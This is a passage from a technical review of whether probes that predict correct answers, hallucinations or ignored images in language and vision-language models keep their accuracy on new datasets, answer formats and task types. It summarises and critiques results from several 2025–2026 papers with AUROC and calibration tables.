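In Qwen, the hardest tasks to transfer to were Causal Judgement, Sports Understanding and StrategyQA, which all have two possible answers. This is partly due to the tasks themselves, since even a probe trained on Causal Judgement had an AUROC of only 0.524, close to chance, on new questions from that task. Guessing may also make the labels less reliable, because the model can give the right one of two answers even when the inserted state carries no useful information. Guessing can't fully explain the result, though, because Qwen's probe for Navigate, which also has two possible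 answers, reached 0.782 on its own task.

The researchers also tested whether the questions in a task share a direction that changes the answer. For each question, they averaged the recovering states and subtracted half the average of the failed states. Turning LLaMA's hidden state at the end of the direct-answer prompt to point in this direction raised mean accuracy from 46% to 85%. When they used the task's average direction instead, accuracy stayed at 46%.

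The 85% isn't achievable on new questions, because building each direction requires knowing the correct answer. Recovering states have enough in common for a probe to recognise them in other tasks, but the direction that leads to the right answer seems to be specific to the question, which limits what we can conclude from the probes' transfer.

### New datasets and new answer formats

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, studied correctness probes directly, and separated a change of dataset from a change of answer format. They used seven datasets in three groups:

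- short answers: TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA
- yes/no answers: BoolQ and StrategyQA
- multiple choice: CommonsenseQA and ARC

For each dataset they trained linear probes on 19 different summaries of the model's activity while it wrote its answer. They then tested each probe on the other datasets. The AUROCs below are averages for Qwen-3-8B, and the last column shows how much of the margin above 0.5 on a familiar format remains on a new one:

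| What the probe reads | New dataset, familiar format | New format | Margin remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | 0.821 | 0.547 | 15% |
| Average hidden state over all tokens and layers | 0.797 | 0.640 | 47% |
| Hidden state at the last token of the answer | 0.792 | 0.603 | 35% |
| Attention to the two preceding tokens | 0.774 | 0.530 | 11% |
| Internal variance | 0.760 | 0.746 | 94% |
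| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.639 | 0.588 | 63% |

For each attention head, the lookback ratio measures how strongly the head attends to the prompt compared with the answer so far. Internal variance consists of three numbers. Two measure how much the hidden states differ between layers, and the third measures the model's uncertainty about each next token.

Someone who chose a probe by testing on familiar data would have picked the wrong one for new formats. On new questions from the training datasets, the lookback ratio averaged 0.824 across five models, and internal variance averaged 0.756. On a new format, however, internal variance scored about 0.20 higher than the lookback ratio in Qwen-3-8B. The lookback ratio's score barely dropped on a new dataset with familiar answers, so testing transfer between datasets would not have revealed the problem either.

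The three groups differ in task and grading as well as format. The short-answer questions mostly test factual recall, BoolQ supplies a passage to read, and StrategyQA requires combining several facts. A drop in probe performance between groups could therefore come from the change in task as well as the change in answer format. The correctness labels also come from different sources, since a language model graded the short answers while a program compared the others with the reference answer.

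### Why a three-number summary can transfer better

Srey and colleagues suggest that raw hidden states and attention values contain biases specific to a task, which a probe learns along with the signal it needs. The formula for the lookback ratio shows how this could happen. For each head, it is

ratio = P / (P + G),

where P is the average attention per prompt token and G the average per answer token so far. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between a 50-token prompt and five answer tokens. Then P is 0.5/50 = 0.01, G is 0.5/5 = 0.1, and the ratio is about 0.09. If the prompt has 500 tokens and the head still divides its attention equally, the ratio falls to about 0.01. A probe trained on brief trivia questions could then give BoolQ questions different scores simply because their passages have different lengths.

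Internal variance gives a probe fewer ways to learn such biases. One of its three numbers is the circular variance. To calculate it, the researchers average the hidden states over the answer's tokens at each layer, scale each layer's average to length 1, average the results over all layers, and subtract the length of that average from 1. The circular variance is 0 if all layers point in the same direction and about 0.29 (1 − 0.71) for two layers at right angles. It measures how much the layers' directions differ but not what those directions are, so it discards most information about the subject or the wording.

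Compression alone does not ensure transfer, since the ten highest token probabilities are also a short summary but did worse than the average hidden state on new formats. Circular variance alone scored only 0.584 on new formats. When a probe reads a single number, training affects its ranking only by setting whether high values mean "correct" or "wrong". The wrong setting would turn an AUROC of 0.70 into 0.30. Srey and colleagues found that such probes, trained on different datasets, sometimes ranked the same test answers in nearly opposite orders.

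Internal variance may not be the best choice for other models. In Gemma-3-12B, hidden states and attention again lost much of their advantage on new formats, but the ranking of the individual summaries changed substantially. The transfer results also come from single training runs, and each dataset had only about 200 to 250 test questions.

Simpler probes transferred better too. On Qwen-3-8B, the researchers replaced the linear probe with a multilayer probe or a small convolutional network. On familiar data, these larger probes improved some weak summaries but gave strong ones little benefit. On new datasets they generally did worse, probably because their extra capacity let them learn more patterns specific to the training dataset. Adding more labels of the same kind also had limited value, as most of the improvement on familiar data came from the first 128 to 256 examples.

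Training on several formats did not guarantee transfer to another. Srey and colleagues trained probes on all seven datasets pooled together, about 7,000 labelled answers, and tested them on single claims from longer texts about subjects such as cities, films and inventions. The best probes were roughly as good as methods that need no training, including some that require five sampled answers. But on Gemma and Llama, the untrained methods were often as good as the probes or better, and some probes were close to chance in particular subject areas.

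### When the task has the same name

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports results in which sharing a task name with the training data is a poor predictor of transfer. The probes predict whether a response contains claims that its source text does not support. A separate language model processes the source, the question and the finished response, and a linear probe takes as input the average of that model's hidden states over the response.

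They trained the probes on 15,090 responses from RAGTruth, which covers question answering, summarisation and turning structured data into text. They then tested them, without further training, on HaluEval, which has question answering, summarisation and dialogue. The ranges cover probes on four different reading models:

| Task | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.858–0.870 | 0.837–0.943 |
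| Summarisation | 0.770–0.838 | 0.643–0.704 |
| Data to text | 0.861–0.880 | Not included |
| Dialogue | Not included | 0.682–0.804 |

The probes did worse on HaluEval's summaries than on its dialogues, even though they had trained on summaries and not on dialogue. The lack of dialogue in training could explain the lower dialogue scores, but not the lower summary scores. The same task label may cover different kinds of document, summary or error in HaluEval and RAGTruth. On question answering, three of the four probes did better on HaluEval than on RAGTruth, so HaluEval's version of that task may be easier.

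Response length could have contributed to the good result on question answering. In RAGTruth, length alone predicted unsupported answers to questions with an AUROC of 0.712, but it was near chance for the other two tasks. Comparing only responses of similar length lowered the pooled AUROC of the best of these four probes on RAGTruth from 0.894 to 0.881, so the probe relied mostly on something other than length there. Length could still have had a larger effect on HaluEval.

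Pooling the task types also raised the score, as in the counting and chart example. In RAGTruth, the share of responses with unsupported claims ranges from 17.8% to 64.3% by task. The same probe's AUROC averaged 0.859 within tasks and was 0.894 when all tasks were pooled.

Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes on up to 428,619 answers to questions without a source text, labelled by how closely they matched a reference answer. These probes scored 0.642 to 0.723 on RAGTruth, while comparable probes trained on the 15,090 RAGTruth responses scored 0.786 to 0.851. Compressing each state to 512 numbers before fitting raised the scores of the RAGTruth-trained probes to between 0.879 and 0.894. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the layers and numerical precision also differed, but the extra examples did not compensate for the change in task and label.

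### Differences between targets and between models

Two probes that read the same hidden state can differ in how well they transfer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B to answer a question, judge its own answer with "Y" or "N", and then answer again. They used TriviaQA and MNLI, a benchmark in which the model decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their probes read the hidden state at the line break between the model's first answer and the instruction to judge it.

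The main probe predicted the model's verdict on its own answer, not whether the answer was correct. On TriviaQA, Gemma approved 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so even a probe that predicted its verdicts perfectly would miss most of the errors. Another probe predicted whether the second answer would be correct when the model had changed a wrong first answer.

Kumaran and colleagues report that the signal for detecting errors transferred between the two benchmarks, but the directions for predicting a successful correction were specific to each. The correction directions had a cosine of at most 0.027, within the range expected of two random directions in Gemma's hidden states. A low cosine alone doesn't prove that the probes would fail to transfer.

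The evidence from MNLI is also narrow. Gemma almost always approved its answers when the correct label was "entailment" or "contradiction", so the analysis includes only the 3,395 questions whose correct label was "neutral".

Transfer also varies between models, even when the task type hardly changes. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* trained correctness probes on each of three sets of factual questions (PopQA, TriviaQA and its own ConfabQA) and tested them on the other two. It measured each probe's margin in accuracy over always predicting the more common label. If 60% of the test answers are wrong, for example, a probe with 80% accuracy has a margin of 20 percentage points. Llama 3.2 3B's probes kept about 81% of their margin on the other datasets, while transfer collapsed for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B.

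Llama's probes also started with a stronger signal. On PopQA, they beat the best classifier based on the prompt alone by 24.9 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B's probes. Model size probably doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B has more parameters than the Llama model, but its probes led by only 5.8 points. Llama's probes were not mainly detecting refusals either, since excluding refusals left about 83% of the margin.

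The paper instead suggests Llama's post-training as the explanation. One stage taught Llama 3 models to refuse questions that they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and the technical reports for Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. This stage may have made it easier to distinguish known from unknown facts in the hidden states. The explanation remains a guess because only one model family was trained this way. Training otherwise identical models with and without this stage would test it.

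## Do probes that predict correct answers in vision-language models transfer to new task types?

Correctness probes for VLMs can keep some of their predictive ability on new kinds of questions, but how much depends on the questions and the VLM. In one broad test, probes trained on everyday photographs did well on other everyday photographs but less well on financial charts and medical images. On college exam questions, their scores ranged from moderately useful to worse than chance.

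### Training on one dataset

Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran this test on VLCB, a benchmark they assembled from existing datasets. They trained every probe on 20,000 questions from GQA, which asks about objects, attributes and positions in photographs, and used another 5,000 GQA questions to choose settings. The test set has 30,514 questions:

| Test set | Questions | Content | Main differences from the training questions |
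|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 12,568 | Objects, attributes and positions | New questions from the same dataset |
| POPE | 9,000 | Whether an object is in a photograph | Dataset; all answers are yes or no |
| GMAI-MMBench | 4,549 | Medical images, such as scans | Images, knowledge and lettered options |
| MMMU-Pro, four options | 1,720 | College-level questions in 30 subjects | Images, knowledge, length and lettered options |
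| MMMU-Pro, ten options | 1,725 | The same pool of questions with more wrong options | As above |
| MME-Finance | 892 | Reading and calculating from financial charts | Images, knowledge and longer answers |
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 60 | Open-ended questions about varied images | Long answers |

A search for duplicates found no image-question pair that appears in both the training and test data. Five GQA training images also appear in POPE, with different questions.

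The six unseen sets are new datasets, but not all of them are held-out task types. Like GQA, POPE has questions about objects in ordinary photographs. About a quarter of the MME-Finance questions test spatial awareness, and GQA also has many questions about position. MMMU-Pro differs most from GQA, but it mixes many operations and also changes the images, subject matter and answer format. The published results score whole datasets, but VLCB stores a category for most questions, so researchers could calculate an AUROC for each operation.

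### The blank-image ranking loss

The method that Khanmohammadi and colleagues propose is called BICR, for Blind-Image Contrastive Ranking. It uses a multilayer probe that reads the last prompt token at the VLM's final layer. For each training question they ran the VLM twice, once with the real image and once with a solid black image of the same size. The probe scores both hidden states, and an extra term in its loss penalises it if the two scores are too close:

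L_rank = Σ yᵢ · max(0, γ − (pᵢ − qᵢ)) / Σ yᵢ.

Here pᵢ is the probe's score with the real image, qᵢ is its score with the black image, and γ is the smallest acceptable gap. The correctness label yᵢ, based on the real image, is 0 for wrong answers, so they add no penalty. Suppose γ is 0.2 and the probe scores a correct answer at 0.8 with the real image. If it scores 0.7 with the black image, the gap is 0.1, which is 0.1 below γ, so the penalty is 0.1. If it scores 0.6 or less with the black image, there is no penalty.

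The full loss is

L = L_bce + β · L_brier + λ · L_rank,

where L_bce is the usual cross-entropy and L_brier is the average squared difference between score and label. An automated search picked β, λ and γ using only GQA questions. Once trained, the probe needs only the hidden state from the real image.

The loss is meant to make the probe less confident when a hidden state looks as if the image contributed nothing. But it requires the same gap between the real-image and black-image scores even when the VLM could answer correctly without the image. A VLM may be just as likely to be right that a banana is yellow when given a black image, but the loss still trains the probe to give the black-image answer a lower score.

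For comparison, Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a probe with cross-entropy alone. They searched the same range of architectures for it, with the same number of trials, so any difference should come from the loss.

### The pooled scores

Averaged over five VLMs, BICR has a pooled AUROC of 0.786 and the plain probe 0.766. But GQA and POPE make up about 71% of the test questions, so these scores mostly reflect everyday photographs. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues weighted each dataset equally, leaving out the tiny LLaVA-in-the-Wild, BICR lost its advantage in ranking, scoring 0.681 to the plain probe's 0.684.

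Pooling also rewards a probe for telling easy datasets from hard ones, as in the counting and chart example. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 88.7% of POPE questions correctly but only 37.2% of the ten-option MMMU-Pro questions. Based on the numbers of right and wrong answers in each dataset, a probe that recognised only the dataset and ranked datasets by the VLM's accuracy would have a pooled AUROC of 0.70 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.75 for DeepSeek-VL2. A probe trained only on GQA cannot learn those accuracies, but it could partly reproduce the ranking if it tends to give unfamiliar or difficult inputs lower scores.

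### The scores on each dataset

The table gives AUROCs for four of the VLMs, with the plain probe first and BICR second:

| Test set | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-NeXT-13B | InternVL3.5-14B | DeepSeek-VL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 0.781 / 0.786 | 0.755 / 0.758 | 0.765 / 0.771 | 0.741 / 0.744 |
| POPE | 0.812 / 0.816 | 0.824 / 0.819 | 0.894 / 0.896 | 0.861 / 0.861 |
| MME-Finance | 0.710 / 0.701 | 0.661 / 0.692 | 0.703 / 0.678 | 0.701 / 0.654 |
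| GMAI-MMBench | 0.684 / 0.647 | 0.611 / 0.612 | 0.668 / 0.646 | 0.582 / 0.597 |
| MMMU-Pro, four options | 0.658 / 0.663 | 0.627 / 0.637 | 0.538 / 0.557 | 0.424 / 0.457 |
| MMMU-Pro, ten options | 0.658 / 0.665 | 0.630 / 0.644 | 0.567 / 0.593 | 0.402 / 0.430 |

Across these four VLMs, the plain probe's margin above 0.5 averages about 74% of its GQA value on MME-Finance, 52% on GMAI-MMBench and 24% on MMMU-Pro. Results on MMMU-Pro vary widely between VLMs. Qwen3-VL-8B's probe keeps 56% of its GQA margin, while DeepSeek-VL2's probe ranks wrong answers above right ones. A probe design that transfers in one VLM may therefore fail in another.

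Increasing the number of options from four to ten changed the plain probe's AUROC by at most 0.03. The two versions share a pool of questions, so the comparison is fairly well controlled, and it suggests that the number of options is not what makes MMMU-Pro hard for the probes.

BICR beats the plain probe on MMMU-Pro for all four VLMs, by 0.005 to 0.033. The largest gains occur where both probes are close to chance or below it. On medical and financial questions, BICR is better for some VLMs and worse for others. The ranking loss therefore does not consistently help on the datasets that differ most from GQA.

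The high scores on POPE may come from detecting whether the VLM is about to answer "yes" or "no", rather than from a general sign of correctness. Half of the questions have the answer "yes", and the last prompt token usually reveals which answer the VLM is about to give. InternVL3.5-14B answered 85.4% of the questions correctly. If all its errors were missed objects, every "yes" would be correct and every error would be a "no", so a probe that detected only the coming answer would have an AUROC of 0.71. Real errors are probably more mixed, but calculating the AUROC separately for "yes" and "no" answers would show how much this shortcut contributes to the scores.

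LLaVA-in-the-Wild has only 60 questions, too few to show reliably whether the probes transfer. Across the four VLMs, the two probes' AUROCs range from 0.46 to 0.78, each with a standard error of about 0.07 or more.

### Why MMMU-Pro is hard to interpret

DeepSeek-VL2 answered only 18.4% of the four-option questions correctly, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Its replies averaged about 30 words, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues stopped every reply at 64 tokens. This limit probably cut off many replies before the VLM had chosen an option, and those replies would count as wrong. If so, the correctness label partly reflects whether the VLM finished its answer in time. A probe trained on GQA, where DeepSeek-VL2's replies averaged eight words, had little opportunity to learn to predict whether a reply would be cut off.

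Qwen3-VL-8B fits this explanation, because its replies on the same questions averaged about five words and its probes transferred best. InternVL3.5-14B fits less well, because it wrote about 30 words per reply on GQA too. Rerunning MMMU-Pro with a higher token limit would show whether the poor transfer comes from unfinished replies or from the questions themselves.

P(True), a much simpler method, did better than the plain probe and BICR on MMMU-Pro for all four VLMs. It shows the VLM its own answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Its AUROC was 0.68 to 0.78 on MMMU-Pro, but only 0.56 to 0.61 on GQA. P(True) has the advantage of having access to the reply, so it may simply detect replies that break off early.

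P(True)'s ranking of answers is useful, even though its probabilities are badly calibrated. Khanmohammadi and colleagues treat these high AUROCs as accidental, because P(True) gives nearly every answer high confidence and the datasets are small, but that explanation is unconvincing. Identical scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, so the small differences in confidence must carry information. MMMU-Pro also has more than 1,700 questions in each version, and the standard error of these AUROCs is about 0.02 or less.

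### Better calibration without better ranking

BICR's clearest advantage on unfamiliar questions is better calibration. On ten-option MMMU-Pro, its expected calibration error is 12.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 41.5% for the plain probe. For DeepSeek-VL2, the figures are 14.9% and 43.1%. The plain probe was trained on questions that the VLMs mostly answer correctly, and its confidence scores remain too high on questions they mostly get wrong.

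The improvement could come from lower scores overall rather than from detecting whether the VLM used the image. Lowering the scores for black images can also lower those for real images, since the same weights produce both. Lower scores overall would improve calibration on hard datasets but worsen it on easy ones. On GQA, BICR's calibration error was indeed higher than the plain probe's for all five VLMs, for example 11.7% against 5.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B. If subtracting a constant from the plain probe's scores before the sigmoid did as well on MMMU-Pro, the black images would not be needed to explain the gain.

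Better calibration did not make the predictions useful for DeepSeek-VL2. On ten-option questions, BICR correctly labelled 84.1% of answers as right or wrong, compared with 40.4% for the plain probe. But 89.3% of the answers were wrong, so labelling every answer wrong would have been more accurate.

### What probes achieve on familiar benchmarks

VLCB doesn't report results for a probe trained on the unseen datasets. The closest comparison is a routing study by Zeng and colleagues, who trained correctness probes for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on several benchmarks. Their standard probe reached an AUROC of 0.766 on MMMU, the benchmark MMMU-Pro was made from. Qwen3-VL-8B's GQA-trained probe reached 0.658 on MMMU-Pro. The VLMs, questions and grading differ, so the gap of 0.108 doesn't measure how much AUROC falls in transfer. But it suggests that VLMs' hidden states can carry more information about success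 on college questions than a GQA-trained probe extracts.

Some of the probe's 0.766 on MMMU may also come from detecting hard subjects. RouteLLM, which assesses the query without using the VLM's hidden states, scored 0.710 on the same benchmark. The gap was larger on A-OKVQA, where the probe scored 0.819 and RouteLLM scored 0.687.

Zeng and colleagues also compared probes on images with probes on text, which matters for anyone who wants to apply results from text-only models to VLMs. They kept the A-OKVQA questions the same but replaced each image with a caption, and recorded new answers and correctness labels:

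| Input | VLM's accuracy | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 78.8% | 0.819 |
| Caption | 68.7% | 0.853 |
| Caption and an unrelated image | 68.3% | 0.847 |

Errors were easier to predict with captions, even when the prompt also contained an image, so the presence of image tokens is not the main cause of the difference. Statistical dependence between hidden states and correctness was also higher with captions, according to two measures that do not require training a classifier.

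This may be partly because captions often leave out the detail that a question asks about, and a missing detail may be easier to detect than a misread image. Zeng and colleagues call the comparison descriptive because the answers and labels changed along with the input. A probe that learned to combine the states of all tokens, instead of using only the last token's state, reduced the gap between captions and images from 0.033 to 0.013.

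Their main method, ReLope, changes the hidden state before classifying it. It copies one layer of the VLM and trains small additional matrices in the copy to predict correctness, leaving the original layer to produce the answer. The copy's output then passes through a bottleneck. Instead of passing on a fixed value for each feature, the bottleneck draws a random value with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and adds a penalty of

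½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

for each one. The penalty is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1, whatever the input. Any feature that carries information about a particular question has to move away from those values and so adds to the loss. Training should therefore keep only features that help enough with predicting correctness to justify their penalty.

ReLope had the highest average AUROC on all five benchmarks with all three VLMs tested. These scores come from familiar benchmarks, with no task type held out. ReLope's bottleneck could help a probe transfer by discarding detail, but it would also keep a shortcut that predicts correctness in the training data. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes trained on one set of medical questions could perform near chance on another.

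### Failures to connect an image with stored knowledge

A VLM may recognise Stonehenge in a picture, and know facts about Stonehenge, yet fail to answer a question about "the place in the image". Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, call this a linking failure. To isolate it, they wrote two versions of each question, one that names the thing and one that refers only to the image. They kept a question only if the VLM met three conditions:

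- It identified the thing in the image.
- It answered correctly when it had both the name and the image.
- It failed when the question gave no name and the image was uninformative, such as random pixels.

The VLMs then answered 84.70% of questions correctly given only the name and 42.05% given only the image. Since the filtering removed most other explanations, a wrong answer to the image version is probably a linking failure.

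Ashok and colleagues trained linear probes to detect these failures from layer 20 of LLaVA-Vicuna-7B. The questions concerned everyday objects and animals from CIFAR100, dishes from Food101, and landmarks. They added OKVQA, a benchmark of questions that need outside knowledge, where the probe had to predict any wrong answer and not only a linking failure. For each of these four datasets, they trained a probe on the other three and let the system skip questions that the probe flagged. The baseline was perplexity, which measures how improbable the VLM found the words of its own answer. Each cell below gives coverage followed by risk, the error rate on the answered questions:

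| Unseen dataset | Perplexity | Probe | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 43.5% / 22.9% | 52.4% / 23.2% | 52.1% / 22.3% |
| Food101 | 56.8% / 15.9% | 59.2% / 16.8% | 60.4% / 15.9% |
| Landmarks | 51.9% / 29.4% | 54.3% / 31.1% | 53.8% / 29.3% |
| OKVQA | 58.0% / 42.1% | 66.6% / 39.2% | 59.0% / 41.5% |

On OKVQA, the probe answered 8.6 percentage points more of the questions than perplexity did, and its error rate was 2.9 points lower. On the other three datasets, it answered more questions but made slightly more errors on those it answered, so which method is better depends on how serious an error is.

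For the averaged predictions, Ashok and colleagues report an absolute gain of 7.87% in coverage and an absolute fall of 0.9% in risk. But these figures match the average relative changes over the four datasets, where a rise from 43.52% to 52.12%, for instance, counts as 19.76%. In percentage points, coverage rose by 3.8 on average and risk fell by 0.3.

Their results also allow an estimate of how much accuracy the probes lost in transfer. On CIFAR100, the more common outcome accounts for 64.0% of cases. The probe answered 52.4% of the questions and was right to do so for 76.8% of those, or 40.2% of all questions. This is only possible if the more common outcome was a correct answer, which leaves 36.0% wrong. Of these, 12.2% were among the answered questions and 23.8% among the skipped ones. The probe therefore sorted 40.2% + 23.8% = 64.1% of questions correctly, allowing for rounding. The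 same calculation for the other datasets gives:

| Dataset | Always predicting the more common outcome | Probe trained on this dataset | Probe trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 64.0% | 98.1% | 64.1% |
| Food101 | 66.5% | 94.6% | 72.8% |
| Landmarks | 52.8% | 92.5% | 67.7% or 73.3% |
| OKVQA | 51.3% | 64.3% | 63.0% or 65.7% |

Two values appear where either right or wrong answers could have been more common. The estimates assume that both sets of results cover the same mix of questions, and a different threshold might have given the transferred probes higher accuracy. Even so, the probes seem to have lost most of their advantage on the three controlled datasets when the kind of thing in the picture changed. On OKVQA, the transferred probe did about as well as one trained on OKVQA, but neither did well.

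None of these tests clearly holds out a task type. Questions about dishes and landmarks differ in subject, but both require the model to recognise something and recall a fact about it, and most OKVQA questions require something similar. Ashok and colleagues also made arithmetic questions from images of handwritten digits, such as adding 17 to the digit shown. A probe trained on those questions reached 99.3% accuracy, but the transfer tests didn't include arithmetic questions. Training a probe on the factual questions and testing it on arithmetic would have been closer to holding out a task type.

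### Predicting accuracy on a whole kind of task

Kim and Moon did hold out task types, using the design described earlier, but their probe predicts a VLM's accuracy on an entire task type, such as counting in TallyQA, rather than whether a single answer is correct. They gave the VLM a description of the task type and two example questions, and asked what percentage of such questions it would answer correctly. The probe used ridge regression to predict the VLM's actual accuracy on the held-out task types from the hidden state where the reply would begin, averaged over several prompts.

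Some kinds of task are hard for every VLM, and a probe could do well by detecting only this shared difficulty. To account for this, Kim and Moon fitted a straight line that predicts a VLM's accuracy on each kind of task from the other VLMs' average accuracy, and kept the differences from the line. GLM-4.6V-Flash, for example, was 8 points above its line on high-resolution search and 5 points below it on visual mathematics. They fitted another line to the probe's predictions and correlated the two sets of differences. A correlation of zero means the probe picked up nothing specific to that VLM.

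They also repeated the test on image conditions, in which the pictures were blurred, reduced in resolution, partly covered or otherwise degraded, or contained more objects to count:

| VLM | Correlation on kinds of task | Correlation on image conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.38 | +0.22 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.24 | −0.11 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | +0.22 | +0.44 |

Only the +0.44 correlation has a 95% interval entirely above zero. But probes on the hidden states of the other two VLMs predicted GLM-4.6V-Flash's results nearly as well, with correlations of +0.35 and +0.33. The correlation was 0.09 higher with its own hidden states, with an interval from −0.11 to +0.28. So whatever the probe detected was also present in the hidden states of VLMs with different strengths and weaknesses.

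This is weak evidence that the information is absent, because each regression had only about 23 kinds of task or 70 image conditions to learn from, and each hidden state contains thousands of numbers. The result also doesn't mean that correctness probes can't transfer. A probe could rank the answers within an unseen kind of task well without predicting the VLM's overall accuracy on it. The correlation also removes shared difficulty, which a warning system could use.

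Kim and Moon then fine-tuned the same three VLMs to state their own accuracy. As a control, they trained each VLM on the accuracy of another VLM with different strengths. They tested all of them on kinds left out of training:

| VLM | Accuracy used for training | Predicted minus actual accuracy, in points | Correct choices of the easier of two unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | +15.6 | 48% |
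| Qwen3.5-9B | Its own | +2.3 | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-4.6V-Flash's | −7.5 | 61% |
| Gemma-4-31B | None | +12.8 | 57% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Its own | −0.9 | 48% |
| Gemma-4-31B | GLM-4.6V-Flash's | −9.1 | 63% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | None | +14.8 | 50% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Its own | +0.2 | 68% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Gemma-4-26B-A4B's | +7.6 | 52% |

The percentages in the last column give more weight to pairs with a larger difference in accuracy. Training each VLM on its own results removed most of its overconfidence on unseen kinds. However, it was still much worse at choosing the easier kind in a pair than a method that used the other VLMs' average accuracy, which was right for 94% to 96% of the same pairs. The VLMs had learned their general level of accuracy and applied it to new tasks. A correctness probe could do the same, so its average score on a new task type might be close to the VLM's accuracy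 there even if the probe could not tell right answers from wrong ones.

Kim and Moon had each VLM answer five questions of each type and averaged the probability it assigned to its own answers, without using the correct answers. Across 26 open-weight VLMs, this average correlated more strongly with model-specific strengths and weaknesses (+0.26) than did the accuracy the VLMs had predicted beforehand (+0.12). This result and P(True)'s results on MMMU-Pro make confidence measured after the answer an important baseline for any probe that reads only the prompt.

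Other VLMs' average accuracy was a better guide to which task types to hand to a stronger system than either kind of self-assessment. On a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is the order of the VLM's actual accuracy, ranking task types by other VLMs' average accuracy scored 0.84, compared with 0.11 for answer probability on five questions and 0.02 for the VLMs' own predictions. Benchmark results from other VLMs can therefore be used to decide which task types to distrust, and a probe can then be used to find the likely errors within each type.

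## Do probes for hallucination and ignored images transfer to new task types?

Researchers have run fewer transfer tests on hallucination probes than on correctness probes. In the most direct test, they trained detectors on yes/no questions about objects and applied them to free-text descriptions of images. A simple probe's performance fell by 32.4%, and a more elaborate detector's fell less. The evidence on ignored images comes almost entirely from probes tested on the same benchmarks they were trained on. For all these probes, AUROC is calculated with failures as the positive class.

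### From yes/no questions to free text

In *VIB-Probe*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a detector that takes the output of every attention head at every layer for a single token. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that bring in information from other tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, and each head outputs 128 numbers, so the input has 131,072 numbers. The detector uses the last token of the answer for yes/no questions, and the last token of each sentence or annotated passage for free text.

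A network compresses this input to 256 features and passes them through an information bottleneck with the same penalty as ReLope's, so a feature is worth keeping only if it helps with the prediction. The loss is the cross-entropy plus β times the sum of the 256 penalties, where β rises to at most 0.0003. A feature with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a penalty of 2.32. If all 256 features were like this, they would add at most 0.18 to the loss, compared with a cross-entropy of 0.69 for a detector that always outputs 50%. After training, the detector uses each feature's mean instead of a random draw.

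The tests used two yes/no benchmarks, POPE and AMBER, which also asks about attributes and relations. The free-text benchmarks were M-HalDetect, in which experts marked passages of image descriptions as accurate or inaccurate, and COCO-Caption, which checks the objects in LLaVA's own captions against annotations. These are the AUROCs on LLaVA-1.5-7B when each detector trained on the benchmark it was tested on:

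| Detector | POPE | AMBER | M-HalDetect | COCO-Caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy of the output | 0.774 | 0.621 | 0.533 | 0.589 |
| RepProbing (last layer's hidden state) | 0.947 | 0.775 | 0.772 | 0.723 |
| DHCP (attention between text and image) | 0.949 | 0.821 | 0.881 | 0.741 |
| VIB-Probe | 0.965 | 0.830 | 0.900 | 0.752 |

To test transfer, Zhang and colleagues trained detectors only on POPE-Popular, the third of POPE that asks about absent objects that are common in the dataset. They then applied the detectors to the other benchmarks without retraining. Moving to free text changes the answer format and also the task, from judging one named object to checking a description. The photographs stay much the same because POPE and both free-text benchmarks take them from the COCO collection.

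The generalisation gap is the drop in performance from POPE-Popular to each other test set. RepProbing declined by 32.4% on M-HalDetect, while VIB-Probe transferred more stably. But the gap also includes the difference in difficulty between the benchmarks. Even when RepProbing is trained on M-HalDetect, its AUROC there is 17.5 points below its POPE score, compared with 6.5 points for VIB-Probe. VIB-Probe would therefore show a smaller gap even if both detectors transferred equally well. Comparing each transferred detector with the same detector trained on M-HalDetect would separate transfer loss from benchmark difficulty.

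The size of RepProbing's loss also depends on which baseline the 32.4% decline is measured from. If the baseline is its POPE AUROC, the decline leaves an AUROC of about 0.62 to 0.64, which is above chance but well below the 0.772 achieved with training on M-HalDetect. If the baseline is 0.772, the decline leaves between 0.45 and 0.52.

Zhang and colleagues credit the bottleneck with filtering out biases specific to a dataset. It clearly helps on familiar data, since removing its penalty lowered the probe's area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of ranking, from 82.4 to 71.9 for LLaVA on M-HalDetect. But VIB-Probe also reads far more of the network than RepProbing does, and either difference could explain its better transfer. Running the POPE-to-captions test with and without the penalty would show whether the bottleneck is responsible.

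A second experiment changed only the images. The detectors trained on ordinary photographs and faced rotated, blurred, brightened or darkened ones. The percentages give the retained margin above 0.5:

| Detector | POPE, original to altered images | Retained | COCO-Caption, original to altered images | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepProbing | 0.947 to 0.769 | 60% | 0.723 to 0.632 | 59% |
| DHCP | 0.949 to 0.848 | 77% | 0.741 to 0.664 | 68% |
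| VIB-Probe | 0.965 to 0.888 | 83% | 0.752 to 0.738 | 94% |

The three detectors score within 0.03 of each other on the original COCO captions, so those scores were of little use in predicting how differently the detectors would perform on altered images. Altering the images was a much smaller change than switching to a new task type, since the questions and tasks stayed the same.

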